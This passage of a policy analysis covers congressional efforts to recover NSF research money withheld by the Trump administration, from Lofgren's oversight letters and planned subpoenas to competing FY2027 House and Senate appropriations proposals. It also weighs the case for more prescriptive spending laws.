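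These are decent arguments for letting NSF choose between fields, but weaker ones for leaving $1 billion or more unspent, especially when NSF had already turned away proposals its reviewers liked. Trump also signed the FY2026 law, and if he wanted to spend less, he could have proposed a rescission and let Congress vote.

Congress can refuse the administration's request for some additional discretion, which was made through the normal budget process. The FY2027 request would raise the limit on how much NSF can transfer into its operating account from 10% to 20%, according to the House Science Committee.

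### From letters to subpoenas

While Democrats were in the minority, their main tool was writing letters, which agencies could ignore. Besides the August letter to Kratsios, Lofgren had demanded answers about the withheld NSF money by November, when FedScoop called it an "apparent impoundment". No reply to that demand seems to be public.

Other departments were also slow to respond. On October 1, Lofgren warned Energy Secretary Chris Wright of consequences if he kept evading questions about cancelled awards, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Demands Answers to Overdue Oversight Requests Regarding DOE Award Terminations* (2026). Less than three weeks later, she pressed him again, along with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026).

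A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. A House committee can issue one by majority vote, or the majority can give its chair that power, so Democrats on the Science Committee will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027. Lofgren prepared for this in November by sending letters asking agencies and companies to preserve their records. In the letters to companies and individuals, she warned that failing to keep records might count as deliberate obstruction of Congress, according to House Science Committee Democrats.

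The most useful documents on the missing money would probably be NSF's successive FY2026 spending plans and its messages with OSTP and OMB about them. Lofgren could also question Stone and the officials who told programme managers to withdraw their recommendations. They may know far more about NSF's accounts than Kratsios does.

The administration could still resist by claiming that Kratsios's advice to Trump is confidential, although that would be harder to argue for a table of directorate budgets. If an official defied a subpoena, the House could vote to hold them in contempt, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. The House could sue instead, but a lawsuit could easily outlast the September 2027 deadline for spending the money.

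### What the FY2027 spending bills would change

The appropriations committees have more direct power because the administration needs their money. They could fix much of the problem with the 5% limit by moving it from the explanatory statement into the law. They could also give each directorate its own appropriation, which would make it far harder for NSF to move money between directorates.

By early December, the House and Senate had not agreed on a bill. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version 32 to 28 on May 13 (AERA, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*, 2026). The Senate committee published its draft only on November 12 (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 2026).

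| Proposal for FY2027 | Money for NSF | How NSF could divide it |
|---|---|---|
| House committee | $7 billion, a 20% cut | Leaves NSF more discretion and does not address the closure of the social science directorate |
| Senate committee | About $8.83 billion, a 1% increase | Rejects the closure and notes that the administration exceeded the earlier limit on cuts |

The Senate's instructions may have the same weakness as the 5% limit. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, the rejection of the closure, the complaint about noncompliance, and the new requirements to publish funding opportunities on time are all report language. If they are not written into the law, NSF could ignore them again. A clear instruction would still help Congress show that NSF knew what Congress wanted, and appropriators could punish the agency in the following year's bill.

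NSF got $8.75 billion for FY2026 and still held back a large part of its research budget, so more money alone would not solve this. An $8.83 billion budget with no binding limits might help our biologist less than a slightly smaller one that required NSF to fund biology.

For Genesis, senators have proposed a $467.8 million spending cap rather than a minimum. The cap would keep the mission from taking too much money from other research at three DOE offices. As with NSF, the limit would be easier to enforce if Congress put it in the law.

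Congress has until December 11, when the stopgap law expires, to pass full-year bills or another stopgap. NSF is also competing for money with other requests, including one the administration was making by November 17 for $50.1 billion to modernise air traffic control, more than five times NSF's annual budget.

### "More prescriptive" laws

Lofgren and Deborah Ross both want Congress to give the administration less choice in how it spends money. Lofgren told FedScoop that the committee would look for language that is "more prescriptive on how money is spent". She said that agencies were withholding money to use it for "their own pet projects" and that Congress had to find ways to prevent that. Ross said Democrats would have to give this administration "much less discretion". A spokesperson for Babin did not respond when FedScoop asked about his strategy under a Democratic majority.

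The Science Committee can write lasting rules for the agencies it oversees, and such rules can work. By law, 41% of the technology directorate's FY2025 budget went to small businesses, according to Widder. Congress could require NSF to spend a minimum share of its budget on basic research, or to publish every large transfer between directorates within a few days.

Congress could also write NSF's social science directorate into law. Widder (2026) points out in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that the directorate has no statutory charter, which makes it easier for the administration to close. He also thinks a 2012 decision to drop Senate confirmation for members of NSF's governing board made it easier for Trump to fire them all. Restoring confirmation would give senators a say over the replacements, but presidents can fire many Senate-confirmed officials, so Congress would need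 to add explicit protection against removal, which the courts might not uphold.

Widder's history of NSF also gives reason for caution about prescriptive laws. He argues that each major authorising law since 2007 has given the agency new duties that it had to carry out even when the promised money never came. For FY2026, Congress authorised $17.8 billion but provided less than half of that. If Congress guaranteed a minimum for every field and then cut the total, NSF would have little left for unexpected discoveries. Requiring NSF to disclose transfers would limit its flexibility much less than fixing every directorate's share.

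Starting in January, House Democrats can pass such a bill without Republican votes, but it would also need to pass the Senate and get either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Attaching a short provision to a spending bill that Trump needs may work better. Congress did this in September, when it used the stopgap law to block OMB's grant rule.
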